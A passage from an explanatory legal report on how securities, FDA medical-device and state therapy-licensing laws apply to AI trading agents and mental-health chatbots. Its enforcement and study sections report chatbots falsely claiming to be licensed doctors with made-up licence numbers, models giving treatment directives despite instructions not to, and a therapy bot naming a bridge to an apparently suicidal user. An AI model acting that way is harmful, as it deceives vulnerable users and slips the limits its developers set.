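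4. Arranging financing: no, unless it can borrow money from the broker to buy more shares.
5. Processing trade documentation: probably not, because the broker sends the confirmations and statements.
6. Valuing assets independently: not if it only passes on market prices. An agent that says a $30 share is really worth $40 is making a valuation.
7. Holding, managing or having access to funds or securities: probably yes. The agent can turn the customer's shares into cash and the cash into other shares. The developer could reply that the agent has no power to withdraw anything, but the staff's wording includes mere access.
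8. Executing or settling trades: probably not. The broker and the market do this after the agent submits the order.
9. Taking or routing orders: probably yes. The agent takes the customer's instructions and sends orders to the broker. It also decides when to sell, which is close to what Judge Failla found missing from Wallet.

A crypto interface that did any one of these things would lose the staff's assurance, and the agent probably does at least three. The agent would also have trouble meeting the condition on software, because a language model does not choose trades by following objective rules that an outsider can verify. A much simpler agent would be closer to a covered interface. For example, it could turn "sell 20 shares at $50 or more" into an order form for the customer to check and submit.

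The brokerage agent's developer might still not be a broker under the ordinary definition, and much could depend on how it is paid. If it charges $20 a month no matter how often the customer trades, and a registered broker handles every order, it looks more like an investment adviser with power over the account. If it receives a share of the broker's revenue from each trade, the case for calling it a broker is much stronger, though a developer can be both a broker and an investment adviser.

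### What the developer would owe

If the developer is a broker, it must register with the SEC and, in most cases, join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees brokers. Its main duties would include:

- acting in an ordinary customer's best interest when it recommends a trade or strategy;
- seeking the best terms reasonably available when it handles an order;
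- supervising its business, which would include testing the agent and watching what it does;
- keeping records of orders and communications;
- holding a minimum amount of capital and protecting any customer assets it holds;
- checking customers' identities and reporting suspicious transactions.

Using AI does not relax these duties. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* reminds member firms that FINRA's rules are meant to be technology-neutral and still apply when firms use AI. Baker Donelson's *FINRA's GenAI Playbook* lists affected areas including supervision, public communications, record-keeping and fair dealing, and warns firms that "The AI did it" will not be a defence. A developer that fails to register when required also risks losing its fees, because customers can ask a court to cancel contracts made in violation of the Act.

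If the developer is not a broker, none of those duties applies to it directly, though it may be an investment adviser with the duties described earlier. Laws against securities fraud and market manipulation apply to it either way, as do ordinary contract and consumer law.

The registered broker that holds the account still has to handle the agent's orders properly, keep records and maintain controls against erroneous trades. But if the broker did not recommend a trade, it may have no duty to consider whether the trade suits the customer. A customer whose outside agent sold everything on a bad day could complain to the broker about a poor price. To recover money for the bad decision to sell, the customer would probably have to pursue the developer, after first establishing what kind of business the developer is.

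## Medical devices: the maker's intended use

The user in the running example has lost half their savings and can't sleep. Securities law governs who may advise them about the money. Software that offers treatment for the insomnia, or for depression that may be causing it, may be a medical device. In both the United States and the European Union, whether it is one depends mainly on what its maker intends it for.

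Under the US definition, almost any article, from an implant to a piece of software, can be a medical device. According to the FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), an article is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. It must also work mainly by means other than chemical action or metabolism, which separates devices from drugs.

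### How the FDA proves intention

The FDA can infer intended use from a maker's conduct as well as its words, but makers have long argued that only their promotional claims should count. The FDA rejected that argument in the Federal Register (2021) when it revised its rule on intended use. It quoted four dissenting Supreme Court justices in a tobacco case from 2000, who had written that the statute "does not use the word 'claimed'; it uses the word 'intended'". The majority had left the question open. The FDA also reasoned that if only claims counted, a maker could escape regulation by making none or by making false ones.

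The agency cited many cases in which courts had looked past the label. Most involved drugs, but the test is the same:

- A shop in Duluth, Minnesota, sold synthetic marijuana as "incense" and marked it "not for human consumption". The defendants knew that customers bought it to get high, and a jury convicted them of selling misbranded drugs.
- Sellers at a rock concert offered balloons of laughing gas in the car park with no label at all. The judge thought the missing label might even strengthen the evidence of intent.
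- A manufacturer denied that its surgeons' gloves were for medical use. Its only customer bought them solely for that purpose, and the cornstarch it used was of a type found only with medical gloves. The court held that the gloves were devices.

Claims matter most when a product has no effect on the body. Honey, for example, counted as a drug because its seller presented it as a cure for various diseases. A product's name and design can also be evidence of its intended use. The FDA's examples include a device called "CardioCalm" and a stent sized for a use other than the one on its label.

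The FDA distinguishes between software functions that are present and those that customers can use. It may not review a function that the maker has locked, but the maker must get any required authorisation before unlocking it. This approach is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which has no separate "therapy" function to lock. A developer can train the model to refuse some requests, but users may find other ways to ask.

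#### When knowledge of actual use counts

A maker's knowledge of how people use its device can help prove intent, but under the Code of Federal Regulations, that knowledge alone is not enough if the device is already lawfully on the market and the users are health care providers. This exception fits the FDA's general policy of not interfering with doctors' judgement about individual patients.

The developer of a general-purpose chatbot probably can't rely on this exception. According to the Federal Register notice, the exception does not apply to products that have no lawful medical use yet, and it concerns use by health care providers rather than consumers. If a developer's own data showed that a million people a week used its chatbot to cope with depression, the FDA could cite that data as evidence of intended use.

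The data might not be enough. Makers of notebooks and search engines also know that sick people use their products, and nobody thinks that makes them device manufacturers. In the cases above, the government had evidence beyond the seller's knowledge, such as an implausible label or a customer with no other use for the goods. A chatbot that writes essays and computer code has obvious non-medical uses, so its developer has a much stronger defense than the incense sellers did.

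Makers have also objected that the rule burdens truthful speech. Courts have generally replied that the government may use speech as evidence of intent, as it does in many areas of law. This reasoning works well for gloves and stents, where the speech is about the product. But a chatbot's product is words, so its developer might argue, as Lowe did about his newsletters, that the government is licensing speech. None of the cases the FDA cited involved such a product.

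### Two apps with the same music

In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act removed several kinds of software from the device definition. One exclusion covers software that helps people live healthily, as long as its purpose is unrelated to disease. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), non-binding guidance dated January 6, explains how the agency applies this exclusion.

Suppose two companies sell identical apps that play slow music. The first company advertises its app as a way to relax and manage stress, and that app is not a device, according to one of the FDA's examples. The second company's app is a device because the company advertises that the app "helps treat an anxiety disorder", a claim the FDA lists as outside the wellness policy.

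A third company could mention anxiety and still avoid most regulation by wording its claim carefully. The FDA accepts claims that a product supports healthy choices which "may help living well with" a chronic condition, as long as the link between those choices and the condition is well established. One of the FDA's examples is software that tracks sleep, work and exercise and may help people live well with anxiety.

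| Claim | Status of low-risk software |
|---|---|
| Helps you relax and manage stress | Not a device, because the statute excludes it |
| Supports healthy habits that may help you live well with anxiety | Possibly a device, but the FDA does not enforce the device rules |
| Helps treat an anxiety disorder | A device that the wellness policy does not cover |

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* draws the same distinction between the first two rows. The second row depends on enforcement discretion, an agency's choice not to enforce a rule. The FDA could reverse that choice with a new guidance document, whereas Congress would have to amend the statute to remove the exclusion in the first row.

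There is a reasonable case for letting one sentence of advertising make this much difference. Someone with an anxiety disorder is more likely to put off seeing a doctor because of an app that promises treatment than because of one that promises relaxing music. The European Court of Justice defended the presentation test for medicines on similar grounds. But the argument depends on buyers paying attention to the claim, and it is much weaker if people with anxiety disorders use the relaxation app in place of treatment anyway.

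#### Limits on the wellness policy

A careful slogan is not always enough, because the FDA also considers advertising, the user interface and what the product does. Features that disqualify a product include treatment guidance, alerts that recommend specific clinical action, claims of "medical grade" accuracy and references to specific diseases. The last of these seems to contradict the policy on "living well with" a condition. But the list appears in a passage about products that measure the body, such as blood-pressure trackers, so the FDA may mean it mainly for those.

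The product must also be low risk. A wearable that estimates blood glucose for people curious about their diet can have an acceptable wellness purpose, but the policy doesn't cover it if it uses tiny needles, because they pierce the skin. The policy also excludes products whose technology may be unsafe without specific controls. The FDA's examples are physical, such as lasers, radiation and electrical stimulation of the brain. The wording is broad enough to include a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions, but the guidance does not discuss that kind of harm.

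*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the FDA's then commissioner, Marty Makary, presented this guidance and another on clinical software as ways to promote AI innovation, although neither mentions AI specifically. It also says it was unusual for the agency to make such substantial changes without first asking for public comment.

The omission creates a practical problem for chatbot makers. The maker of a music app can check every screen before release and remove the word "anxiety", but a chatbot writes new text for each user and may name a disorder or suggest a treatment that its maker never advertised. Few open-ended chatbots could safely rely on the wellness policy if those replies count as part of the product's functionality. But excluding the replies would let a company promise only relaxation while its chatbot routinely gives psychiatric advice.

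### Software that advises doctors

The Cures Act also excludes some clinical decision support, which is software that helps health professionals make decisions about patients. The FDA issued new guidance on this exclusion on January 6, 2026, and replaced it on January 29. According to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the later version, software must meet four criteria to be excluded:

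1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a continuous series of glucose readings.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

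The first two criteria concern the type of data, so they depend partly on technical form. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but continuous readings from a sensor are a pattern, and software that analyses them remains a device. The other two concern the software's relationship to its user. A language model could have difficulty meeting the fourth, because its fluent explanation of a recommendation may not reflect how it produced that recommendation.

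The biggest change in 2026 was to the treatment of software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. Under the 2022 guidance, such software was a device. A specific output or directive still fails the third criterion, but the FDA now does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other requirements. Gonzalez and Newberger found the new position "a bit confusing".

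The FDA gives two examples that differ only in timing. One program uses a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test to predict the risk of future cardiovascular events, for a doctor to consider, and the FDA does not intend to regulate it. The FDA does intend to regulate a second program, which uses the same information to predict the risk of an event in the next 24 hours. The FDA doesn't explain the difference in this passage of the guidance, but a doctor facing an emergency presumably has less time to question the software. The FDA examines function and risk much more closely here than it does with the two music apps.

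This exclusion does not cover a chatbot that advises patients, because it applies only to software for health professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's other digital health policies still cover device software for patients and caregivers. The same model could therefore be a device when a company offers it to a patient as a treatment, but not when it gives the patient's psychiatrist options to consider.

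#### Telling a chatbot not to act as a device

*Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tested whether instructions could keep a general-purpose model from producing device-like output under the FDA's criteria. The study gave GPT-4 and Llama-3 the criteria, told them to comply, and asked for help with a range of medical scenarios. Some prompts also included worked examples.

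Both models complied in the preventive care scenarios but often did not in emergencies. With instructions alone, 100 percent of GPT-4's responses and 52 percent of Llama-3's were device-like, for example because they gave a specific diagnosis or treatment directive. Adding examples did not fix the problem. Both models also gave device-like answers when the researchers posed as a desperate junior doctor.

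GPT-4 and Llama-3 are old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. The researchers also applied the FDA's earlier guidance, and the agency has since relaxed its position on single recommendations. That change might not have helped much in the emergency scenarios, given how the FDA treats the 24-hour prediction. It is also hard to call the emergency answers bad behaviour, because when someone has stopped breathing, a clear instruction is a better reply than a list of options with references.

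The study shows that a disclaimer or a system instruction may not reliably control what a model does. It does not show that GPT-4 was a medical device, because the legal test depends on the developer's intent and the study measured output. The results could still be useful evidence. A developer that knows its product regularly gives treatment directives, and leaves it unchanged, would find it harder to argue that those directives are unrelated to its intended use.

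### The European approach

EU law gives the maker's stated purpose even more weight. In *Brain Products v BioSemi* (2012), the European Court of Justice considered ActiveTwo, a system that records electrical activity in the human brain. BioSemi sold it without certifying it as a medical device and said it was not for medical use. A competitor, Brain Products, argued that under the wording of the EU directive then in force, anything designed to investigate a physiological process was a medical device.

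The judges agreed with BioSemi that equipment for investigating the body is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. They noted that many sports products measure how organs work, and saw no justification for requiring medical certification for all of them. They also relied on the directive drafters' statement that software used in a medical setting is not a device unless its manufacturer specifically intends it for a medical purpose.

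*Snitem and Philips France* (2017) involved software with a much clearer medical purpose. Philips sold a program for intensive care and anaesthesia that could warn doctors about unsafe drug combinations and excessive doses. The program already had the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements, but France also required national certification for software that helps doctors prescribe. Philips and the industry association Snitem challenged the French rule. Philips wanted its software to count as a device because a country may not require its own certification for a device that already has the CE mark.

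The European Court of Justice held that a software function that uses a patient's own data to detect such dangers is a medical device, even though it does not act directly on the body. A function that only stores or transmits records is not a medical device, so a single program can contain both device and non-device modules, and only the device modules need certification.

The two decisions are consistent because both required a medical purpose. In *Brain Products*, the maker's purpose could keep an instrument out of the category despite what it measured. In *Snitem*, the judges also examined what each function did with the data. The EU's current Medical Device Regulation, from 2017, keeps this approach. It defines intended purpose by what the manufacturer says in the label, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation, and its preamble excludes general-purpose software and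 software for well-being.

A chatbot developer that never mentions health would therefore seem safer from medical device regulation in the EU than in the US, where the FDA can also rely on design, distribution and known use. The difference may be smaller in practice, because a regulator still has to decide to bring a case. The EU approach is more predictable for makers of research equipment and sports watches. It protects customers less when a company knows they use its product as a treatment but avoids saying so.

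### The FDA's meeting on AI therapists

On November 6, 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, about generative AI for mental health. The chair, Ami Bhatt, opened by saying that the meeting would focus only on products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent mental-health conditions, not on "broadly available generative AI tools", according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). By then the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, but none that used generative AI for mental health.

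The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes an imaginary patient whom the panel discussed. A doctor has diagnosed the patient with major depressive disorder. The patient is often tearful and refuses to see a therapist, but is willing to try software. The doctor prescribes a chatbot, built on a large language model, that imitates a conversation with a human therapist. The chatbot is for adults aged 22 or over who are not already in therapy, and the patient uses it alone at home.

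Panel members thought such a device could widen access to care, especially in rural areas, and could help identify patients who need more support. They worried that it might miss signs of self-harm, invent advice or encourage dependence. Their advice included:

- Before prescribing: a health professional should evaluate the patient, look for other medical causes and agree a plan in case symptoms get worse.
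- Evidence: trials should compare the chatbot with something better than a waiting list, and should measure how well patients function as well as their scores on a depression questionnaire.
- Design: one tap could connect the patient to further help, including emergency services.
- Labelling: the patient should know that the therapist is an AI, what it is for, how the maker tested it and what happens to their data.
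- After release: the maker should watch for declining performance, overuse and a gradual shift away from the intended use.

The FDA then asked about wider uses. The panel was willing to consider sale without a prescription to people already diagnosed with depression, but only for mild cases and with strong evidence of safety. It saw much greater risk in a chatbot that diagnoses and treats depression without a clinician, because diagnosis involves ruling out other illnesses and assessing the risk of suicide. It considered a chatbot that does this for several conditions the riskiest. Members wanted still stronger evidence for children and adolescents, and were very uncomfortable with letting them use such a product without a clinician.

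Several speakers returned to the products that Bhatt had set aside. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association described a grey area in which companies market products for one purpose but people use them as mental-health tools. William Agnew and Desmond Ong, both academic researchers, presented evidence that general-purpose models can reinforce delusions and respond unsafely to questions about suicide. Sneha Dave, who runs an organisation for young adults with chronic illnesses, wanted the FDA to regulate AI companions as devices.

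Others defended the existing boundary. Thomas Hull represented Slingshot AI, whose app Ash offers support with stress and relationships. He argued that well-designed wellness chatbots are low risk and that FDA policy already deals with the main dangers. His company has an obvious interest in that conclusion. Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, replied in effect that the categories overlap, since a vulnerable user can quickly go from mild problems to a crisis.

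The FDA had a legal reason to limit the meeting, because its authority over devices depends on intended use. But the panel spent a day designing safeguards for a hypothetical prescription chatbot, while many people were already confiding in chatbots available without a prescription. Those safeguards could help only if companies offered their products as treatments, or if the FDA was willing to infer that purpose from other evidence.

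### The August 2026 discussion paper

The FDA returned to the subject on August 18, 2026, with a paper on all medical devices that use generative AI. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions for the public in it, including some about AI agents. The FDA's paper suggests grading risk on two scales: what the software does, and how serious the consequences would be if its output were wrong. A chatbot that explains a leaflet would presumably rank below one that changes a patient's medication.

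The paper also suggests testing a device's competence, an approach the FDA says is "inspired, at a high level, by how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed", according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. A maker would first test the software against benchmarks and then confirm its performance in clinical use, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices*.

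The amount of monitoring after release could then depend on the risk. At the 2025 meeting, Patricia Areán, a clinical researcher, suggested using clinicians' credentials as a model.

Under another proposal, a model's developer could give the FDA a confidential file about the model, and other companies that build devices on it could refer to that file in their own applications. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), filing it would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective.

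These are mostly function-based ways to evaluate a device, but they apply only after a product has qualified as one. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* does not change which products qualify. The agency presents the paper as a basis for discussion, with no change in policy, and leaves open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out the ideas. The comment period closed on October 19, 2026.

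### The companion, with and without "depression"

The companion in the running example has a warm manner and leads a depressed user through therapy exercises. Suppose its maker advertises it as "therapy for depression". That is a claim to treat a disease, so the companion is a device. If the maker instead advertises "a friend for stressful days", it can argue that the companion is wellness software. The difference in duties is large:

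| Duty under US device law | "Therapy for depression" | "A friend for stressful days", if the FDA accepts the wellness purpose |
|---|---|---|
| FDA review before sale | Yes, probably with clinical trials | No |
| Registration with the FDA | Yes | No |
| Quality management system | Yes | No |
| Labelling | Instructions, warnings and a summary of the clinical evidence | No device labelling rules |
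| Prescription | Probably, as for most authorised mental-health software | No |
| Major updates | New review, or a plan for changes that the FDA has approved in advance | No review |
| Reports of serious harm | Yes | No |

The review route would depend on the device's risk and novelty. A maker can use the 510(k) process if its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA has a category for computerised behavioural therapy, but a chatbot that composes its own replies may differ too much from the products in it. The maker might then need the De Novo process, which is for new devices of low to moderate risk, or full premarket approval if the risk is high.

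Deleting "depression" from the advertisements would not necessarily be enough. The FDA could also look at the exercises, at a questionnaire that scores the user's symptoms, or at emails in which staff discuss how to attract depressed customers. A name like "MoodCure" would also count against the maker. The evidence would be much weaker if the companion offered only friendly conversation and general tips on sleep.

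Some products fall between these two versions. The FDA does not enforce device rules against software that gives people with a psychiatric diagnosis a "skill of the day" for coping with anxiety. The agency might treat a companion that did only this the same way, but one that chooses a course of therapy based on a user's symptoms does considerably more.

If the companion's maker rents its model from another company, the duties would fall mainly on the maker, which chose the medical purpose and wrote the label. The model's developer could offer the same exercises through its plain chatbot and probably stay outside device law, as long as it did not promote that use. A user might therefore get nearly identical help from a regulated device and an unregulated chatbot.

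This gives companies a reason to describe their products vaguely, but the prospect of insurance coverage gives some a reason to be specific. Bradley Karlin of ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, told the advisory committee that insurers tend to favour prescription products cleared by the FDA, and did not yet cover standalone chatbots. A company that wants insurers to pay may decide to run a clinical trial so that it can market its product for depression, while one that relies on monthly subscriptions has much less to gain from doing so.

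Laws against deceptive advertising would still apply to the wellness version, and some states separately restrict AI therapy. But if the companion missed a suicidal message and the user died, device law would not require its maker to report the death to the FDA. The maker of the version for depression might have to report it, and the agency could then check whether the same failure was putting other users at risk.

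## Licensed professions: therapy and legal advice

The companion's maker may avoid federal device law by taking "depression" out of its advertisements. It still has to consider state licensing laws, which control who may work as a therapist. Several states have recently extended these laws to AI.

Licensing law uses two kinds of rule. A title rule restricts who may use a professional name, such as "architect" in the UK. A practice rule restricts who may do the work, whatever they call themselves. Many professions are subject to both. In California, a person without a licence may neither practise psychology nor claim to be a psychologist, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

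A title rule is form-based and easy to apply, but an unlicensed person can avoid it by using a different title. A practice rule is function-based, so it has to describe the work. Describing the work is fairly easy for surgery but hard for therapy, because friends and priests also listen to people and reassure them.

Legislators wrote most of these rules for humans. California's bans on false medical titles, which date from 1980 onwards, explicitly covered only individuals and corporations that posed as medical providers, according to the committee's analysis *AB 489* (2025). It was unclear how the bans applied to a chatbot that called itself a nurse.

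### Title rules for chatbots

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) lets licensing boards enforce the existing title rules against anyone who "develops or deploys" an AI system that uses a restricted term in its "advertising or functionality". It also bars companies from implying that AI advice comes from a licensed human. Each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation.

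Because AB 489 covers an AI product's functionality, a developer could keep "doctor" off its website and still break the law if its chatbot introduces itself as a doctor. The developer of a general chatbot therefore has to train or instruct the model not to claim a licence. But AB 489 does not stop the chatbot from leading a user through therapy exercises, as long as it never suggests that a licensed professional is involved.

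Tennessee's simpler law, in force since July 1, 2026, prohibits anyone who develops or deploys an AI system from advertising that it "is or is able to act as a qualified mental health professional" (LexBlog, 2026). People can sue over violations. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) includes Tennessee, but a company can sell the same chatbot there if it advertises it as a supportive friend instead of a mental health professional.

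### Practice rules for chatbots

Illinois went further in August 2025. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* prohibits anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act defines therapy as any service meant to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioural health. That definition alone would cover a meditation app. The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and publicly available "self-help materials and educational resources" that do not "purport to offer therapy".

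The plain chatbot's developer would probably rely on the self-help exception. It could describe the chatbot as a general writing and research tool and add a notice that the chatbot is not a therapist. The state could reply that a chatbot that answers a distressed person for an hour is not "materials" in the way a workbook is, and the Act doesn't settle the point.

Illinois also limits what licensed therapists may do with AI. They can use it for scheduling, billing and notes, but may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, detect emotions, or communicate therapeutically with clients. These limits seem to rule out a chatbot that a psychologist chooses for a client and monitors every day. The FDA's advisers had wanted roughly that kind of professional involvement to make such products safer.

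The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) combines a title rule with a narrower practice rule. A provider may not state or imply that its AI is a therapist or can provide professional mental health care. It also may not offer a system "specifically programmed to provide a service or experience" that would count as professional care if a human provided it. This bill, too, exempts self-help products that do not purport to offer professional care.

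The phrase "specifically programmed" helps a company with a general-purpose model. The plain chatbot can discuss depression, but nobody programmed it specifically for that. The companion's maker has a weaker argument if it wrote instructions telling the model to deliver a course of cognitive behavioural therapy, a common treatment that teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts.

Nevada's title rule covers a chatbot's own statements only if the provider "knowingly" caused or programmed them, a limit that California's rule seems to lack. A company could argue that it never meant its model to invent a degree, although that argument would weaken once users had complained.

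In June 2026, Rhode Island copied the structure of Illinois's law almost word for word and Vermont passed its own version, according to *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey published by the app company Veisund. Ruder adds Colorado and Maine. Moen left out any law he could not read on an official site, which may explain the difference.

California almost adopted a practice rule, SB 903. Its author, state senator Steve Padilla, wanted to let AI support clinicians but not practise psychotherapy (Ibarra, *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice*, 2026). The bill would have barred companies from offering therapy through a companion chatbot, according to a California State Senate press release. One reason for it was that chatbots were reportedly still claiming to be licensed doctors and psychologists despite recent legislation (California Senate Privacy, Digital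 Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee, *SB 903*, 2026). The final votes were 40–0 in the Senate and 74–1 in the Assembly, but the governor vetoed the bill on September 30, 2026 (LegiScan, *CA SB903*, 2026).

### Laws that permit the chatbot and add duties

Utah allows therapy chatbots and regulates them. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025) define a "mental health chatbot" as one that holds conversations similar to the confidential ones a person would have with a licensed therapist, if its supplier represents, or "a reasonable person would believe", that it can provide therapy or help someone manage a mental health condition. The definition excludes guided meditations and other scripted content.

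The second part makes disclaimers less reliable. If millions of people treat a general chatbot as a counsellor and it responds like one, a reasonable person might believe that it can help with anxiety even if the terms of service deny it. EU law similarly judges a medicine's presentation by the impression it gives an ordinary consumer.

A supplier in Utah must tell users that they are talking to AI before they start, whenever they ask, and when they return after more than a week. It may not sell what users type or use it to choose advertisements for other products. A supplier can also gain a defence against claims of unlicensed practice by filing a safety policy with the state and following it. The policy must explain how licensed therapists help develop the chatbot, how the chatbot responds to an immediate risk of physical harm, and how the supplier tests that its output "poses no greater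 risk" than therapy with a licensed human. The last requirement is demanding because the supplier would need good evidence about the risks of both human therapy and its own product.

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers "companion chatbots", which it defines as AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The definition does not mention therapy. It excludes bots used only for customer service or similar business purposes, as well as some video game characters and simple voice assistants.

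This is a function-based test of what a product can do, so a notice saying "this is not a companion" should make no difference. A general chatbot that remembers its users and chats warmly with them may well qualify. Its operator must then:

- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service;
- tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would be misled;
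- remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that they are talking to AI;
- report its crisis referrals to the state each year from July 2027.

People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The definition is broad enough to include chatbots that few people would call companions, but covering too many chatbots does less harm here than in Illinois, because the operator only has to add safeguards.

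New York enacted similar rules earlier in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025). By October 2026, Moen had found twelve companion laws in eleven states. California added further requirements on September 10, 2026, when the governor signed SB 1119. The law requires independent child-safety audits and lets a harmed child, or a parent acting for that child, sue, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

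| Law | What triggers it | Can a general chatbot stay outside by disclaiming therapy? | Money at stake per violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois therapy act | Offering therapy | Perhaps, under the self-help exception | Up to $10,000 |
| Nevada AB 406 | Claiming to provide care, or specific programming for it | Probably, if its output is consistent with the disclaimer | Up to $15,000 |
| Utah HB 452 | A therapy-like conversation, plus a claim or a reasonable belief | Not reliably | Up to $2,500 |
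| California AB 489 | Implying a health licence | Yes, if the chatbot never implies one | Depends on the existing title rule |
| Tennessee SB 1580 | Claiming to be a mental health professional | Yes, if its marketing is consistent with the disclaimer | $5,000, according to Moen |
| California SB 243 | Being capable of companionship | No | At least $1,000 in damages to an injured person |

### Enforcement so far

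Pennsylvania has used an ordinary medical licensing law against Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, a service where users talk with customisable characters. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), filed on May 1, asks a court to stop the company from practising medicine unlawfully. The state's Medical Practice Act allows an injunction without proof that any individual was injured.

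Although the state is relying on a practice rule, much of its evidence is about titles. A false Pennsylvania medical licence number is a key part of its argument, according to *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026). White, a reporter for Spotlight PA, found that characters on five other sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) also gave a false licence number when asked.

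In some of these tests, the reporter had to write the description that made the character a doctor. Companies could argue that a user who has just invented a doctor is unlikely to be fooled by it. Character Technologies also says that its characters are fictional. StockGeneration's operators made a similar argument when they called their stock exchange a game, but the First Circuit did not treat that label as decisive. A fictional doctor who asks about real symptoms and gives a real diagnosis raises much the same problem.

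Private plaintiffs are making related claims against general chatbots. A lawsuit reported in September 2026 alleges that ChatGPT broke California law when it advised a man on mental health treatment (CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*). In another case, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT effectively practised medicine without a licence when it designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication. She later died (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). In these cases, courts could decide whether a general-purpose product can break professional licensing rules through its answers alone.

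The therapy laws have also changed what companies offer. In September 2025 the Associated Press reported that Slingshot AI had blocked its app Ash in Illinois and was urging would-be users there to write to their legislators. Another company, Earkick, had stopped calling its chatbot an "empathetic AI counselor" and now used the term "chatbot for self care".

### What a ban could cost

A ban on AI therapy is over-inclusive if it keeps people from a treatment that works. The Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* criticizes AB 406 on this ground, warning that it could deny residents safe and effective care. The best-known evidence for the critics comes from Therabot, a chatbot that Dartmouth College researchers built for therapy and trained on dialogues written for that purpose.

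Heinz, Mackin and colleagues tested Therabot in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, published in NEJM AI in 2025. They recruited 210 adults who had significant symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to use the chatbot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Both groups completed symptom questionnaires at the start, after four weeks and after eight.

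| Symptoms | Average fall after 4 weeks: Therabot / waiting list | Average fall after 8 weeks: Therabot / waiting list | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 6.13 / 2.63 points | 7.93 / 4.22 points | 0.85–0.90 |
| Generalised anxiety | 2.32 / 0.13 points | 3.18 / 1.11 points | 0.79–0.84 |
| Eating disorder risk | 9.83 / 1.66 points | 10.23 / 3.70 points | 0.63–0.82 |

The scores in each row come from a different questionnaire, so points are not comparable between conditions. Cohen's d is standardised, and psychologists conventionally call 0.8 a large effect. Participants used Therabot for more than six hours on average and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with a human therapist.

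These results are impressive, but a waiting list is an easy comparison. People on it know they are getting nothing, so some of Therabot's benefit may have come from attention or from expecting to get better. The researchers also monitored the conversations, and staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate response, such as medical advice. The trial therefore supports a purpose-built chatbot monitored by people, which is close to what Illinois prohibits, but is much weaker evidence for an unsupervised general chatbot.

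*Increasing Engagement with Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy (CBT) Using Generative AI* reports a trial with a tougher comparison and a more modest result. McFadyen and colleagues gave 540 people either an AI therapy app from the company Limbic or digital workbooks. The app's users returned more often and spent much longer on the exercises, but the two groups' symptoms improved by similar amounts overall. Several of the researchers worked for Limbic. If a chatbot is about as good as a workbook, a ban harms patients less than the Therabot figures suggest, though it would still be odd to ban the chatbot and allow the workbook.

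#### Conversations in a crisis

The case for restrictions rests mainly on rare conversations that go badly wrong. Moore and colleagues, in *Expressing Stigma and Inappropriate Responses Prevents LLMs from Safely Replacing Mental Health Providers* (2025), gave chatbots messages that a therapist should recognise as dangerous. In one, a user said they had just lost their job and asked about tall bridges in New York. A commercial therapy bot offered sympathy and then named a bridge. Licensed therapists responded appropriately to such messages 93 percent of the time, more often than the chatbots did.

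McBain and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Clinicians had rated how risky it would be to answer each question. ChatGPT and Claude generally handled the least and most risky questions as the clinicians would have wanted, but all three were inconsistent on the questions in between.

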